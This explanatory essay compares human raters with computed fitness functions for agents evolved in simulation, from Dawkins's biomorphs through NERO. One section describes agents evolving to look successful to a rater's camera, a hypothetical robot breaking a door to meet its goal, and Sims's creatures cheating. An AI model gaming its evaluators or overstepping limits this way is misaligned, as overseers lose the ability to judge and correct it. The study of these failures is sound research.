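# Human judgement in place of a fitness function for agents evolved in simulation

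## How simulated evolution works and where a human judge comes in

Simulated evolution is a way to design things on a computer through copying, random change and selection. These things can be pictures or melodies, but they are often agents (simulated creatures, robots or game characters that act in a virtual world). An evolutionary algorithm, the program that runs the process, tests a group of agents, lets the better ones reproduce with small random changes, and repeats. Usually a fitness function, a program that scores each agent, determines which ones are better. In interactive evolution, human judgement replaces the fitness function. People watch the agents or interact with them, and their preferences determine which ones reproduce.

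Each agent comes from a genome, a stored description that is usually a list of numbers. Some of the numbers may describe a body. *Evolutionary Robotics*, an article in the online encyclopedia Scholarpedia, gives the examples of whether to add a body part and how far a joint can turn. Others may describe a controller, the program that turns what the agent senses into movement. If the controller is a neural network, the numbers are the strengths of its connections. Sims (1991), in *Artificial Evolution for Computer Graphics*, borrowed the biologist's distinction between the genome, which random change acts on, and the finished creature, which selection acts on. A human can therefore be the judge without reading a genome or knowing why a certain list of numbers makes a creature that limps.

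A run starts with a population of genomes, commonly random ones. The algorithm builds an agent from each genome and lets it behave for a while in the simulation. It then gives every agent a score (evaluation) and chooses parents, with higher-scoring agents more likely to be chosen (selection). Mutated copies of the parents' genomes make up the next generation. In Sims's method, every number in the genome lies between 0 and 1, and each has a 20% chance of changing by a random amount of up to 0.4 in either direction (far more than in nature, as he remarked). When a child had two parents, Sims mostly took each number from one or the other with equal probability.

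The loop contains no knowledge of how to walk, and it makes progress only if some of the mutations happen to help. Bullock (2006) pointed out that this demands a lot of a genome, since a few random changes will probably break an ordinary computer program, whereas an animal's slightly altered offspring usually remain viable. The loop also needs many trials, which is why, according to Bongard (2013), researchers often run it in simulation first. It needs few assumptions about the problem, but nobody can guarantee that it will find the best solution, or when.

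A fitness function can be very short. For walking, an obvious choice is the straight-line distance between where the body's centre starts and where it is ten seconds later. Nature has no such function; animals live, breed and die, and fitness summarises the result. The essay *What you always wanted to know about genetic algorithms* compares the fitness function to a narrator who stands in for the organism's whole life in its surroundings and merely reports the births and deaths. Somebody has to write this function, and in the walking example it measures only distance. Distance is a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the quality the designer wants.

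### One generation, judged twice

Suppose a designer wants to evolve walkers and has a population of nine. Each walker is built from a genome of ten numbers that set its leg lengths and joint timing. The simulation runs each walker for ten seconds. Everything in the table is invented.

| Walker | What it does | Distance (m) | Expected children, scored by program | Expected children, picked by person |
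|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Walks with even steps | 3.1 | 1.55 | 4.5 |
| B | Topples forward and lies still | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| C | Hops on one leg | 3.6 | 1.8 | 0 |
| D | Stands and trembles | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | Shuffles without lifting its feet | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0 |
| F | Somersaults | 4.4 | 2.2 | 0 |
| G | Limps | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| H | Walks evenly, but in a circle | 0.3 | 0.15 | 4.5 |
| I | Crawls on its knees | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0 |

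When the program chooses the parents, it gives each walker a chance equal to its share of the nine walkers' total distance, which is 18 metres. It draws a parent nine times, once for each child in the next generation. The somersaulting walker F has a 24% chance at each draw, which gives it about two children on average. Walker H has a good gait but ends up almost where it began, so its chance at each draw is less than 2%, and it has an 86% chance of leaving no children.

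A person can do the scoring instead. She watches nine short clips in a grid, is asked to click on the two best walkers, and picks A and H. The algorithm gives those two a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The other steps are the same as before. It turns the scores into chances of selection, draws nine parents, copies their genomes, mutates the copies, builds nine new walkers and starts the simulation. The somersaults are gone, and about half of the new generation now descends from the walker that goes in circles. A lucky mutation in the timing of one joint might be enough to straighten its path. Whether the person judged better than the program depends on what the designer wanted, since a designer who only needs a walker to cross a room quickly may not mind somersaults.

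Lund, Miglino and colleagues (1998), in *Evolutionary Robotics: A Children's Game*, had children develop robot controllers without programming. The researchers chose interactive evolution because they doubted that anyone knew how to construct the mathematical fitness function. Takagi (2001), in his survey *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, reports that the children chose among nine moving Lego robots at a time. He was surprised that interesting movement appeared after only five to seven generations.

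A person can do part of the evaluation and leave the rest to a fitness function. In a 1992 project on a six-legged robot, which Takagi counts as the first use of the method in engineering, a human observer judged the swing of each leg. Once the legs moved properly, a fitness function rewarded the coordination of all six, measured by how long the robot travelled without tottering. Other researchers, who evolved rules for parking a car, divided the evaluation by criterion instead of by stage. A function measured how well the rules parked the car, and a person judged whether anyone could understand them.

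### Biomorphs, images and a definition

The biologist Richard Dawkins wrote the program from which this line of research descends. He wanted to show readers of *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) how far small changes can go when selection accumulates them. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, he recalls that the first version had nine numeric genes, which governed the growth of a branching figure he called a biomorph. The screen showed a parent surrounded by fourteen offspring. When the user clicked on one, it moved to the centre and fourteen new offspring appeared around it. The program had no fitness function. Dawkins later increased the number of genes to sixteen, adding some for symmetry and repeated body segments, which allowed a much wider range of creatures. The judge's influence is therefore limited, because the user can only breed forms that the genome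 can express.

Sims took the idea from Dawkins and applied it to computer graphics. He evolved plants from 21 growth parameters, and images from mathematical formulas that could grow longer by mutation. The user looked over a grid of samples and chose one or two to reproduce. Evolutionary algorithms with a computed score usually have populations of a hundred to a thousand or more. Sims kept his at 20 to 40, partly because a person can only look at so many samples. He also argued that when success is a matter of opinion, there is no single best answer to miss, and many different results may be worth having. Acceptable plants typically took 5 to 20 generations, and interesting images often took 10 to 40. Some users had a goal in mind, and others followed whatever looked interesting.

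By 2001 Takagi had surveyed about 250 papers on interactive evolutionary computation, the field's name for interactive evolution. He defined it as evolutionary computation in which a human user replaces the fitness function. He also recorded a broader usage, which covers any evolutionary optimisation with an interactive interface between human and machine. His survey kept almost entirely to the narrow sense, which is the useful one for comparing human judgement with a computed score. Pei and Takagi (2018), in *Research Progress Survey on Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, add that every evolutionary algorithm has an interactive version, because the rest of the algorithm stays the same when a human replaces the fitness function. Their keyword search found 1,267 papers up to 2017.

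Relatively few of these papers concern agents, at least in the period Takagi covered. He counted 42 entries for graphic art and animation and 29 for industrial design, but 14 for control and robotics. A person can judge a still image in a second but needs ten to judge a walking agent. Takagi put the usual limit at 10 or 20 generations because raters get tired.

### What raters do

A rater is a person, paid or unpaid, whose judgement of agents the algorithm uses. At minimum, a rater picks agents, as users of the biomorph program did. Takagi treats picking as a two-level rating scale and notes that researchers also call it simulated breeding. A pick takes one click but gives the algorithm little information. In the invented run above, the person's two clicks put the hopping walker and the trembling one on the same level.

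Scores give the algorithm more information. If the rater gives each walker a mark from 1 to 5, the algorithm gets information about all nine, but the rater has to make nine decisions. Pei and Takagi describe these marks as relative, discrete and noisy. Raters compare the agents in front of them with one another rather than against a fixed scale such as metres, so a 5 in the first generation and a 5 in the tenth may go to walkers of very different quality. Two walkers with the same mark may also differ.

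In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two agents and says which did better instead of scoring them. Nine walkers form 36 pairs, which is too many to show in every generation, so the algorithm has to use fewer. A knockout tournament finds a winner in eight comparisons but provides little information about the losers. In the abstract of a talk, Takagi compared these methods and argued that tournaments and simple picks both converge slowly because they provide too little information. He thought the best method available at the time, in both effort and speed, was pairwise comparison within differential evolution, an algorithm in which each child competes only with its own parent and the better of the two survives. A generation of nine parents and nine children then needs only nine comparisons.

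Any form of judgement can come from one person or from many. A single rater has a single taste, even if it wavers, but with a crowd the designer needs a rule for combining answers. In one performance of GenJam, a program that evolves jazz solos, the audience's majority verdict steered the music. Designers of web advertisements counted customers' clicks as votes, so some raters may not have known they were rating anything. Raters may be volunteers, like the children with their Lego robots or visitors to an exhibition, or they may judge as part of their work. Three professional tasters from a Berlin coffee roaster, for example, judged evolved blends until they could not tell the result from the target coffee.

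It also matters whether the rater watches or takes part. A recording lets any number of people judge the same ten seconds and watch it again, but a rater who sees recordings one after another must compare each clip with a memory of earlier ones. Some qualities can be judged only by interacting with the agent. Takagi describes an arm-wrestling robot whose controller had first learned to win. The next stage aimed to make the robot feel like a human opponent, which only the person wrestling it can judge. In another project, people taught tricks to a pet robot by touching one sensor for approval and another for disapproval. A rater who acts inside the simulation beside a game character is in much the same position. When the rater takes part, no two trials are alike, because each agent has to respond to the rater's own moves, and a poor performance may be partly the rater's doing.

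### When people also make the candidates

In all of these arrangements the computer produces the variation and people only choose, but in some other systems people produce the variation as well. *Interactive One-Max Problem* (Cheng and Kosorukoff, 2004) uses the term human-based genetic algorithm for a system in which people both evaluate candidates and create or modify them. The approach began with text, because nobody then knew how to program a computer to combine two answers in ordinary language into a sensible third. *Human-Based Evolutionary Computing* (Nickerson, 2013) describes crowds whose members invent ideas, rank them, and modify or combine the ideas of others.

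Cheng and Kosorukoff tried to measure how much the extra freedom helps. They asked ten people to evolve the colour white from a population of 16 colours. In one version people could only select colours, while in the other they could also use a slider on each colour to adjust the mutation or recombination that produced it. By the strictest of three measures of whiteness, people needed 27 generations (148 seconds) with selection alone and 11 generations (104 seconds) with the sliders. Every participant used the selection-only version first and the sliders straight afterwards, so practice may account for some of the difference.

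The distinction is easy to blur in practice. Takagi mentions a project in which simulated robots had to fetch a flag without colliding. After the first run failed, the researchers looked at the partly successful control rules of the 21st generation and directed the program to search near them. It had a working set by the 23rd. The researchers had not written any rules, but they had examined the agents' rules and steered the variation, which a rater who only watches behaviour cannot do. When people contribute designs or directions like this, a good result may be due to their ingenuity as much as their judgement, so it is weak evidence of how well human judgement replaces a fitness function.

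## Why use human judges

One reason to use human judges is that people can often recognise a behaviour they cannot define. Most people can tell a limp from a healthy walk at a glance, but few could write down the joint angles and timings that separate the two. Like Takagi before them, Lehman and Miikkulainen argue in *Boosting Interactive Evolution using Human Computation Markets* that interactive evolution is useful when a fitness function is hard to write but people can easily see whether a solution is good. Josh Bongard's group at the University of Vermont also makes a safety argument, that an agent may satisfy a fitness function without doing what the people who wrote the function wanted.

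### Recognising, making and defining

Lehman and Miikkulainen point out that judging something usually takes less skill than making it. It is easier to recognise a good novel than to write one, and easier to recognise a back-flip than to do one. They compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions are easy to check but hard to find. The difference disappears for trivial work, since reading a novel made of random words may take longer than producing it. For harder work, people can breed things they would not know how to build, as farmers did with crops.

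Human judges and fitness functions both evaluate behaviour without having to produce it, so the fact that judging is easier than making does not by itself favour a person over a program. The argument for human judges depends on whether a behaviour is easier to recognise than to define. A program could check a back-flip fairly well by testing whether the body turns once backwards in the air and lands on its feet, but nobody has a short test for a good novel. The argument is therefore strongest for behaviours that resemble the novel, such as moving gracefully or being interesting.

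Even when the desired behaviour can be defined, the definition may not be enough to evolve it. A function that rewards only a finished back-flip gives every agent in a random first generation a score of zero, so selection has no basis for preferring one agent over another. Lehman and Miikkulainen stress that scores have to rise fairly smoothly from the random starting agents to the solution, and that the functions people think of first often miss the intermediate steps. The designer therefore has to know in advance roughly how the behaviour will develop. A fitness function can also lead evolution towards a dead end, which researchers call deception. Gomes (2013) notes that as tasks become more complex, the function becomes harder to write and deception becomes more likely.

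Bongard's group also has a practical reason to avoid writing fitness functions, which is that it would need so many. In *Crowd grounding*, Matthews and Bongard let members of the public invent commands for simulated robots and received 641. A conventional approach needs a separate function for each command, including commands like "be interesting" that nobody has formally defined. People can sometimes demonstrate the behaviour instead, but it is hard to show a round robot how to roll. Judging the result requires neither a formula nor a demonstration. However, the five most popular commands were walking, jumping, running, clapping and rolling. A designer could write a passable function for at least some of these, so they are not good examples of behaviour that cannot be defined.

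### A fitness function for schooling fish

A school of fish is easy to recognise, and Zaera, Cliff and Bruten tried to evolve one in *(Not) Evolving Collective Behaviours in Synthetic Fish* (1996). According to Felt and Koonce's *Evolving Flocking Navigation Controllers for Adaptive Swarms* (2012), each fish swam in three dimensions, with realistic mass and drag, and steered by a neural network that received simulated vision.

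The algorithm needed a number measuring how well the fish were schooling. Craig Reynolds's well-known "boids" rules animate flocks by making each animal stay near its neighbours, avoid hitting them and match their heading and speed. According to Ward, in *Evolving Collective Behavior in an Artificial Ecology*, Zaera and his co-authors applied these rules to their fish but found that the rules did not describe all the characteristics of a school. They also wrote that, as far as they knew, nobody who studied collective behaviour in real or artificial animals measured schooling with a single number. They ran evolution for 100 generations, and no controller produced anything resembling schooling. They concluded that designing a fitness function for this behaviour is at least as hard as tuning a controller by hand. If they were right, evolution saves the designer no work here, because anyone able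 to write the function could have programmed the fish directly.

Felt and Koonce, two students at Swarthmore College, suspected that the fault lay elsewhere. The networks had only five hidden units, 100 generations seemed too few, and the simulator was very complicated. They tried again with simpler agents that moved in two dimensions and knew exactly where their nearest neighbours were. Most of their runs used groups of 10 agents, a population of 300 genomes and 1,000 generations. In their first fitness function, each agent earned a reward for every other agent in the group, equal to

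x · e^(−x/100) / (1 + e^(10 − 0.1x)),

where x is the square of the distance between the two. The reward is close to zero when the agents touch, reaches its peak when they are about 12 units apart, and has almost vanished at 30 units. This looks like a reasonable translation of "stay close, but not too close". The agents it produced collapsed into a clump.

The students then subtracted 100/x from the reward to punish crowding. This time the agents formed a well-spaced cluster that moved slowly together and looked like a flock, but in longer simulations they drifted steadily apart. Rewards for moving in the same direction, staying near the centre of the group and approaching food produced, at best, new kinds of near-flocking. Felt and Koonce came to agree with Zaera and his co-authors about how much effort it takes to design the function.

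The students could see what was wrong each time, but they could not turn their ability to recognise flocking into a formula. Two failed attempts do not show that the formula is impossible to write, though, and flocking did later evolve under computed scores. Scoring agents individually on Reynolds's rules tended to give small, separate flocks, while scoring the whole group gave a single flock. Neither team of students tried a human judge, and a judge has nothing to select if none of the early fish show any trace of schooling. There are also other ways to avoid scoring schooling. In one that Ward describes, the fish live in an artificial ecology and their fitness depends on their energy, so schooling can evolve if it helps them survive.

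### An eight-legged robot scored by hand

In *Cellular Encoding for Interactive Evolutionary Robotics*, Gruau and Quatramaran (1996) had a person judge the neural networks they evolved to control OCT-1, a real robot with eight legs, each of which could lift and swing. Earlier work on a simulated six-legged robot had needed over 1,000,000 evaluations on a parallel computer. On the real robot, a person took a few minutes for each evaluation, and once took an hour to decide whether the robot was turning or going straight. Gruau and Quatramaran could do a few hundred evaluations at most.

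They began with a single leg. A person pressed a button to order a power stroke, in which the leg pushes against the ground, or a return stroke, in which it swings forward again, then watched the leg and gave it a mark. The leg had to meet a checklist, which included starting to move at the signal, reaching the right heights, lifting before it swung forward and touching the floor before it pushed back. The checklist set a range of possible marks, and the person chose one within the range by feel. They adjusted the ranges as the legs improved. This stage used 20 controllers and about 30 generations, for up to 600 evaluations, each needing only a few seconds of movement.

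Next they gave the evolved leg controller to all eight legs and evolved a network to coordinate them. The population started at 32 and fell to 16 after five generations. In the first generations, the person rewarded any leg that moved rhythmically, even if the robot went nowhere. Later the person favoured robots with more legs moving in rhythm, and finally those whose legs moved in the right order. The person threw out motionless robots without marking them. The person also used the marks to keep the population varied. A promising new gait got a good mark so that it would survive, but if the same gait kept coming back, the person might kill it to stop it from taking over.

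Gruau and Quatramaran did five runs, each lasting about two days if nothing went wrong. In one, they accidentally typed a mark of 23, far above the threshold for success, and the program stopped. In another, a typing error gave a bad robot a high mark, and it reproduced so much over the next three generations that they had to discard the whole population. The last run succeeded in its seventh generation. The robot walked smoothly with four legs on the ground and four in the air, and its legs were still in step after 20 minutes. It covered 7.5 centimetres per second, compared with 5 for a program written by an engineer. The engineer's program sent commands to the legs less often, and Gruau and Quatramaran estimated that it would have reached 6.4 if it had sent them as often. It also moved only one leg at a time.

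They put the cost of the solution at 200 evaluations, which must leave out the 600 they spent on the leg. The drop from 1,000,000 is still enormous, but the human judge deserves only part of the credit. Gruau and Quatramaran also split the problem in two, built an eightfold symmetry into the genome and improved the way in which a genome grows into a network. (They were far from the most intrusive designers in the field. By their account, the 1992 six-legged project had left the algorithm only four numbers to find at each stage.)

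Gruau and Quatramaran doubted that scoring the robots automatically by distance walked, instead of having a person judge them, would have succeeded, even in a week of simulation. They never tested this, but watching the robot gave them two reasons. Some robots in the first generation moved their legs at random and still went forward quite a bit, because the leg controller lifted the leg on every forward swing and lowered it on every backward one. A distance score would have ranked these robots at the top, and their descendants would have filled the population. The person learned to recognise them by the noise of their motors and deleted them at once. Other robots were stepping stones, intermediate forms that lead to a good solution without resembling it. They waved one leg rhythmically in the air and went nowhere, so they would have scored zero for distance, but their networks contained an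 oscillator, which the later walkers needed.

This reasoning about distance as a score is convincing, but it depends on how much the judge knew. Someone asked only to pick the best walker might well have chosen a randomly twitching robot, since it was the one that moved. The person who preferred the waving leg understood that walking requires rhythm and had a plan for the next ten generations. Gruau and Quatramaran suggested that a non-scientist could have done the breeding, which seems optimistic unless someone first explained the plan. They did not claim to have shown that breeding is more efficient, because they estimated that a person could have written a network for the same gait by hand in a few hours, or in a day without the right training.

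### Could someone program the judge's rule?

A person who judges consistently must be following some rule, and a programmer may be able to write that rule down. Gruau and Quatramaran planned to reward rhythm, then more legs, then coordination, which they said was simple to do by eye and would be difficult to program. But the computer sent the signals that moved the legs, so a program could have measured their rhythm and timing. Once a breeder has worked out which stages matter, a fitness function can reproduce much of the judgement.

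People often cannot state the rules they judge by. A program that gives the same verdicts as a particular person may well exist, but a designer cannot use it until somebody finds it. Felt and Koonce could easily tell a flock from a clump, but they did not find a formula for the difference by introspection.

A list of the person's choices does not reveal the rule either. In the invented run with nine walkers, the person picked the one that walked with even steps and the one that walked evenly in a circle. She may have been looking for even steps, an upright body, or feet that leave the floor in turn. All of these rules fit her two picks, but an upright walker with an uneven step would satisfy only some of them. More picks would rule out some candidate rules, but someone would still have to think of the right one.

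Her rule may also depend on more than the agent in front of her. Gruau and Quatramaran gave a waving leg a relatively good mark in the first generation because nothing better existed, and they sometimes killed a good gait because it had become too common. Their judgements could be consistent even though the same behaviour received different marks at different times. A program that reproduced them would need information about the whole population and what the breeder intended to do next.

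Sometimes a person discovers what she wants only when she sees it. Gruau and Quatramaran had intended each leg to finish its return stroke in the air and come down at the start of the next push. The evolved leg came down at the end of the return stroke instead, and they accepted it. Later they realised that it was better than their plan, because each leg was off the ground only in the middle of its swing and the robot seldom lost its balance. A fitness function based on the original plan would have penalised this leg. The objection still leaves open the possibility that a program could learn the rule from a person's judgements without anyone stating it.

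### The argument for giving up the objective function

Fitness functions are hard to write, and Bongard's group also worries about those that work exactly as written. *Morphology dictates a robot's ability to ground crowd-proposed language* (Mahoor, Felag and Bongard, 2017) imagines a household robot that is sent to fetch a book from a room with a jammed door and breaks the door down. Its owners add a penalty for breaking doors. The next time, the robot is sent for a life-saving medicine, finds the door jammed and comes back with nothing. Mahoor and her co-authors blame both outcomes on trying to communicate what people want through an objective function alone. (An objective function is any formula that a system is built to maximise or minimise, and a fitness function is one example.) They connect the problem to what the philosopher Nick Bostrom called perverse instantiation, in which a system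 fulfils the letter of a goal in a way its makers never intended.

Any fitness function a designer writes will leave out something she cares about. Selection favours agents with high scores, including those that earn them in ways she would reject. Human judges who replace the fitness function can watch the agents and reject these ones, even if nobody foresaw what they would do.

The twitching robots support the first part of this argument. They would have earned a good distance score without walking in any useful sense, and the person who heard them deleted them. The argument's weak point is the assumption that agents will not evolve to exploit the rater's impression as they would a distance score. Selection favours whatever makes raters approve, so an agent that looks from the camera's position as if it is doing the task will reproduce as successfully as one that is doing it. There are documented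 cases of agents that misled raters in this way. An agent can do this without any intention to deceive, as long as a mutation improves the appearance and the rater cannot see the difference.

In an experiment by Mahoor and colleagues, viewers of a live stream typed their approval or disapproval of simulated robots. The researchers used these reactions as a proxy for human values because nobody can measure the values themselves precisely. The algorithm compared the robots partly on the number of approvals minus the number of disapprovals, which is still a formula, even though people supply its inputs. A robot could raise its total by obeying the command it was given, or by doing something funny enough that viewers approved anyway. The robots chosen by the crowd produced too few interesting new behaviours, so the researchers also bred a second population with an ordinary fitness function, which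 rewarded robots for moving differently under different commands, and regularly added one of its members to the first.

A human judge has an advantage over a fixed fitness function because she can change her mind. If she discovers in the fifth generation that her favourite walkers are dragging a leg on the side away from the camera, she can stop choosing them. A fitness function that doesn't penalise the dragging will keep giving them high scores until someone notices and rewrites it. But the judge can only select against behaviour she sees. If no door jams during the trials, for example, she can't select against robots that would break a jammed door.

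Mahoor and colleagues therefore argue that a safe robot must be able to predict how people would judge an action before it acts. A robot that had learned to do this could, in principle, predict that people would approve of breaking a door for the sake of the medicine but not for a book. They acknowledge that prediction is not enough, since a robot could expect disapproval and break the door anyway.

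## Why compute fitness instead

Fitness functions are hard to write, but most designers who evolve agents still write one, mainly because computing fitness is fast. A computer can often simulate a ten-second walk in less time than a person needs to watch it, and scoring the walk takes one subtraction. The computer can also test many walkers at once. When a person is the judge, the simulation can still run quickly, but the algorithm can't breed the next generation until she has judged the current one. She can speed up the recordings, but if they play too fast, she won't be able to tell a limp from a healthy walk.

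Computing a score also takes resources. *Combining GPU and CPU for accelerating evolutionary computing workloads* (2025) notes that realistic physics requires a lot of computation, then compares a standard robot simulator with a version for graphics processors. These chips can run many simulations at once, but the gain shrinks once the chip is fully occupied.

### Karl Sims's virtual creatures

In 1994, three years after breeding images by eye, Sims produced the standard example of agents evolved on a computed score. The genome described both the creatures' bodies, which were made of rigid blocks connected by joints, and their controllers. Each part of the genome described a block, its joint and the neurons inside it. A growing creature could use the same part several times, so one description of a segment could produce a long tail.

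Sims wrote a different fitness function for each behaviour. For swimming, he scored speed by the greatest distance the creature's centre of mass reached from its starting point, which gave little credit for swimming in circles. He gave extra weight to the end of the test so that a single initial push would not earn a high score. For walking, he used the same measure but ignored vertical movement. Each creature first had to settle on the ground, since a tall one could otherwise gain speed by falling over. For jumping, he scored the greatest height that the creature's lowest part reached. For following, he moved a light between trials and averaged the creature's speed towards it.

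A population typically had 300 creatures, and a fifth of them survived each generation. The survivors had children in proportion to their scores. About 40% of the children were mutated copies of one parent, and the rest combined two parents. After 50 to 100 generations, Sims inspected the best creatures from each run. Many swimmers paddled or wagged a tail, while others rowed with pairs of flippers or wound through the water like snakes. On land, some creatures crawled on leg-like limbs, some moved like inchworms, and others rocked themselves forward by waving a limb in the air. Jumping produced less variety. Some of the creatures evolved to follow a light tracked it wherever it was, while others failed to turn when it was in certain positions. Sims's accompanying video, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, also has outtakes of creatures that found unexpected ways to cheat.

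A run of 100 generations took about three hours on a parallel computer with 32 processors. It involved up to 30,000 tests of ten seconds each, which would take a person 83 hours to watch. The computer saved time almost entirely by running tests in parallel. The run used about 96 processor-hours, so each processor simulated creatures at roughly the speed a person could have watched them.

People can also work in parallel. A hundred raters could watch the 30,000 clips in under an hour, although paying them shifts the budget from computers to people, according to the lecture slides *Collaborative Neuroevolution Overview*. Sims thought scoring every creature by hand would take too much patience. He suggested that a user could look at the winners of several finished runs and start new runs from the ones she liked. She would judge perhaps a few dozen creatures, after the fitness function had filtered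 out the thousands of failures.

### Checking and repeating a score

Other researchers can read a fitness function, run it on their own agents and compare the results. *Evolutionary Brain-Body Co-Optimization Consistently Fails to Select for Morphological Potential* (2025) uses Evogym, a simulator in which soft robots made of square cells move by stretching and shrinking. A robot has at most 500 time steps to cross the terrain. It scores −5 if it doesn't move, about +1 if it arrives at the last step, and more if it arrives sooner. Another team using the same software and settings can score its own robots on this scale, whereas a human rater's 4 out of 5 isn't tied to a fixed scale like this one.

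A written score also makes it possible to find a mistake and redo the work. *Panini* (2026) describes a search for robot bodies that scores each body by how far it moves when its joints follow one fixed rhythm. This takes little compute because no body has to learn its own way of walking. To test whether this score predicts how well a body performs after training, the researchers also trained a controller for each body by trial and error. They call this reinforcement learning, although the training method was a kind of evolutionary algorithm. On 28 bodies the two scores were unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.007, where 1 means that two rankings agree perfectly and 0 means that they are unrelated.

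Those bodies were made before a correction to how the program attached limbs. The researchers generated 28 new ones, added three of the system's final designs and scored all 31 both ways. The correlation rose to 0.35, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, and they concluded that the score that took less computation was too weak to rank bodies on its own. To repeat the comparison with human judges, they would have needed either the same people, who had already seen the earlier robots, or new people, whose tastes would differ.

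Still, a computed result can be repeated only if someone keeps what that requires. The researchers took the two final correlations from text that the program had printed on a computing cluster. They had not copied over the results for individual bodies, so they could not check or plot the correlations.

### Replaying the evolution of nervous systems

The most ambitious project of this kind would be to evolve human-level intelligence. In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) asked whether engineers could do this by repeating on computers what natural selection did on Earth. They wrote that the fitness function typically requires more computation than any other component of an evolutionary algorithm. For intelligence, it would probably have to simulate each creature's brain as it developed, learned and thought, so they used neuron counts to estimate how much computation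 this would take.

There are about 10^19 insects alive at any time. If each has as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 10^5, that makes 10^24 neurons, and Shulman and Bostrom multiplied by ten to cover other animals. They then supposed that a computer had to run these 10^25 neurons through a billion years of evolution in a single year. Simulating one neuron for one second takes about 1,000 arithmetic operations with a very simple model and up to about 10^10 with a detailed one, while models that treat groups of neurons together could be 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than the simple one. Their answer was between 10^31 and 10^44 FLOPS (arithmetic operations per second). The fastest supercomputer of the time managed 10^16. (Multiplying their stated figures gives about 10^34 at the low end, but a factor of a thousand makes little difference here.)

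This figure assumes no efficiency gains and leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and surroundings. Shulman and Bostrom expected engineers to need far less computation than the figure suggests, because much of natural selection acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as resistance to parasites. A designer could also replace a creature's whole life with a short artificial test. They could not say how much these gains would reduce the computation, but mentioned 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude as possibilities.

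They did not discuss human raters, so this estimate is an inference from their figures. If each insect lives for a year, a billion years contain 10^28 insect lives. If all eight billion people on Earth judged one insect every second for a year, they would make about 2.5 × 10^17 judgements, or one for every 40 billion insects. People could judge a tiny sample or help to design the test, but a program would have to make nearly all the decisions about which insects reproduce.

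The conclusion depends on how much engineers could reduce the computation, and how. If they cut it by 25 orders of magnitude entirely by testing fewer animals, only 1,000 would remain, and one person could watch ten seconds of each in under three hours. If they reduced the computation per test instead, the number of animals to judge would stay the same. The estimate is therefore a strong argument against human raters for anything like a literal replay of evolution, but it is little evidence against using them in a much more efficient search.

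### Changing the score instead of judging each agent

A person can guide evolution without judging individual agents, by deciding what the fitness function should reward. Stanley, Bryant and Miikkulainen (2005), in *Real-Time Neuroevolution in the NERO Video Game*, describe a game in which the player trains a team of simulated robots to fight another player's team. She places enemies and walls on a training field and sets a row of sliders. Each slider controls how strongly the program rewards or punishes one measurable thing, such as approaching an enemy, hitting a target or getting hit. A robot's fitness is

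w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ,

where each w is the setting of a slider, positive or negative, and each z says how many standard deviations the robot is above or below the average on that measure. Without this conversion, a measure with large numbers, such as distance in centimetres, would drown out one with small numbers, such as hits.

Among the nine invented walkers from the first section, for example, F travels farthest, 1.7 standard deviations above the average. It is also the only one that somersaults, which puts it 2.8 standard deviations above the average on that measure. If a designer sets the distance slider to +1 and the somersault slider to −1, F scores 1.7 − 2.8 = −1.1 and drops from first place to last. C, which hops on one leg, moves into first place. To get rid of the hopping as well, the designer needs a third slider, and somebody has to write a program that measures hopping.

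In the game NERO, 50 robots train at the same time. At short intervals the program removes one of the worst and replaces it with a child of better ones. Starting from random neural networks, 90% of the robots learned to approach an enemy in an average of 100 seconds over ten runs, though the researchers decided partly by eye when a team had succeeded. Human involvement slows the game down, because it runs at a speed the player can follow. But the player gives one set of instructions for the whole team, while someone rating each robot would have to give 50 marks.

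The player also uses judgement in designing the exercises. One trainer noticed that chases in battle often ended against the outer wall, where robots that had learned to attack from behind could not get around their opponents, so the trainer set up an exercise with an enemy gun against a wall. The team learned to fire when the gun pointed away and to back off when it turned towards them, and won the first tournament. The developers gave up on evolving aiming, though. They could have rewarded hits, but learning to aim was slow and ugly to watch, so they programmed the aiming themselves.

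A fitness function is certain to give an agent the same score twice only if the agent behaves the same way both times. In NERO, the physics engine is slightly random, so no two games are identical and the same robot can earn different scores. Stanley and colleagues therefore averaged each robot's scores over repeated trials, gradually discounting the older ones.

### Selection by survival

A simulated ecology needs neither a score nor a judge. Agents that find enough food have offspring, and the others die out. *Sexual Swimmers*, a simulation of swimming creatures that prefer mates of certain colours, has no fitness function and no separate generations. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) supports this approach by arguing that people put a lot of work into designing rewards and learning methods that might evolve on their own.

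Bejjani, Van Amburg and colleagues (2025) at Harvard's Kempner Institute tried this with more than 60,000 agents at once in *The Emergence of Complex Behavior in Large-Scale Ecological Environments*. The agents live on a grid and have to collect water, energy and biomass, the material that bodies are made of. An agent can reproduce once it has enough to provide for a child, which inherits its neural network with small random changes, and nothing else determines which networks spread.

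In one of these worlds, a beach, agents without a sense of direction wandered onto dry land, could not find their way back and died of thirst. Their biomass stayed on land, until the sea no longer held enough to support the population. Agents with a compass faced the same problem, but some of their descendants began to walk inland, eat the biomass left there and return to the water. In worlds of at least 256 by 256 squares, this behaviour evolved in all 12 runs with a compass and in one of 12 without. Populations on a 128-by-128 grid died out at about 25 times the rate of those on a 512-by-512 grid.

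The largest runs took about ten hours on a single graphics processor. A rater who spent one second on each of 60,000 agents would need almost 17 hours to judge the population once. But people were still important for understanding what had evolved. Bejjani and colleagues call their three-dimensional viewer critical for discovering the trips inland and the hunting of other agents, which were not obvious from the summary numbers. To count the trips across many runs, they then wrote a measure that detects drops of at least 10% in the biomass lying on land.

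The drawback is that a designer cannot ask for a particular behaviour. She can choose the terrain, the senses and the rules for food, then see what evolves. If she wants a graceful walker, she has to build a world where grace helps an agent eat, which may be harder than writing a fitness function. Aaron Walsman, who led the Kempner project, wants to learn which conditions produce which behaviours. He does not present the project as a new way to engineer AI systems in the near term, according to *What Happens When AI Isn't Trained, But Evolves?* (John, 2026).

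### When a measurement is enough

A fitness function can reward solutions its programmer never thought of, although it measures only what the programmer chose to measure. Sims's function for walking contains nothing about inchworms or limbs waving in the air, but he could count creatures that moved in these ways as successes because he used "walking" loosely, for any movement over land.

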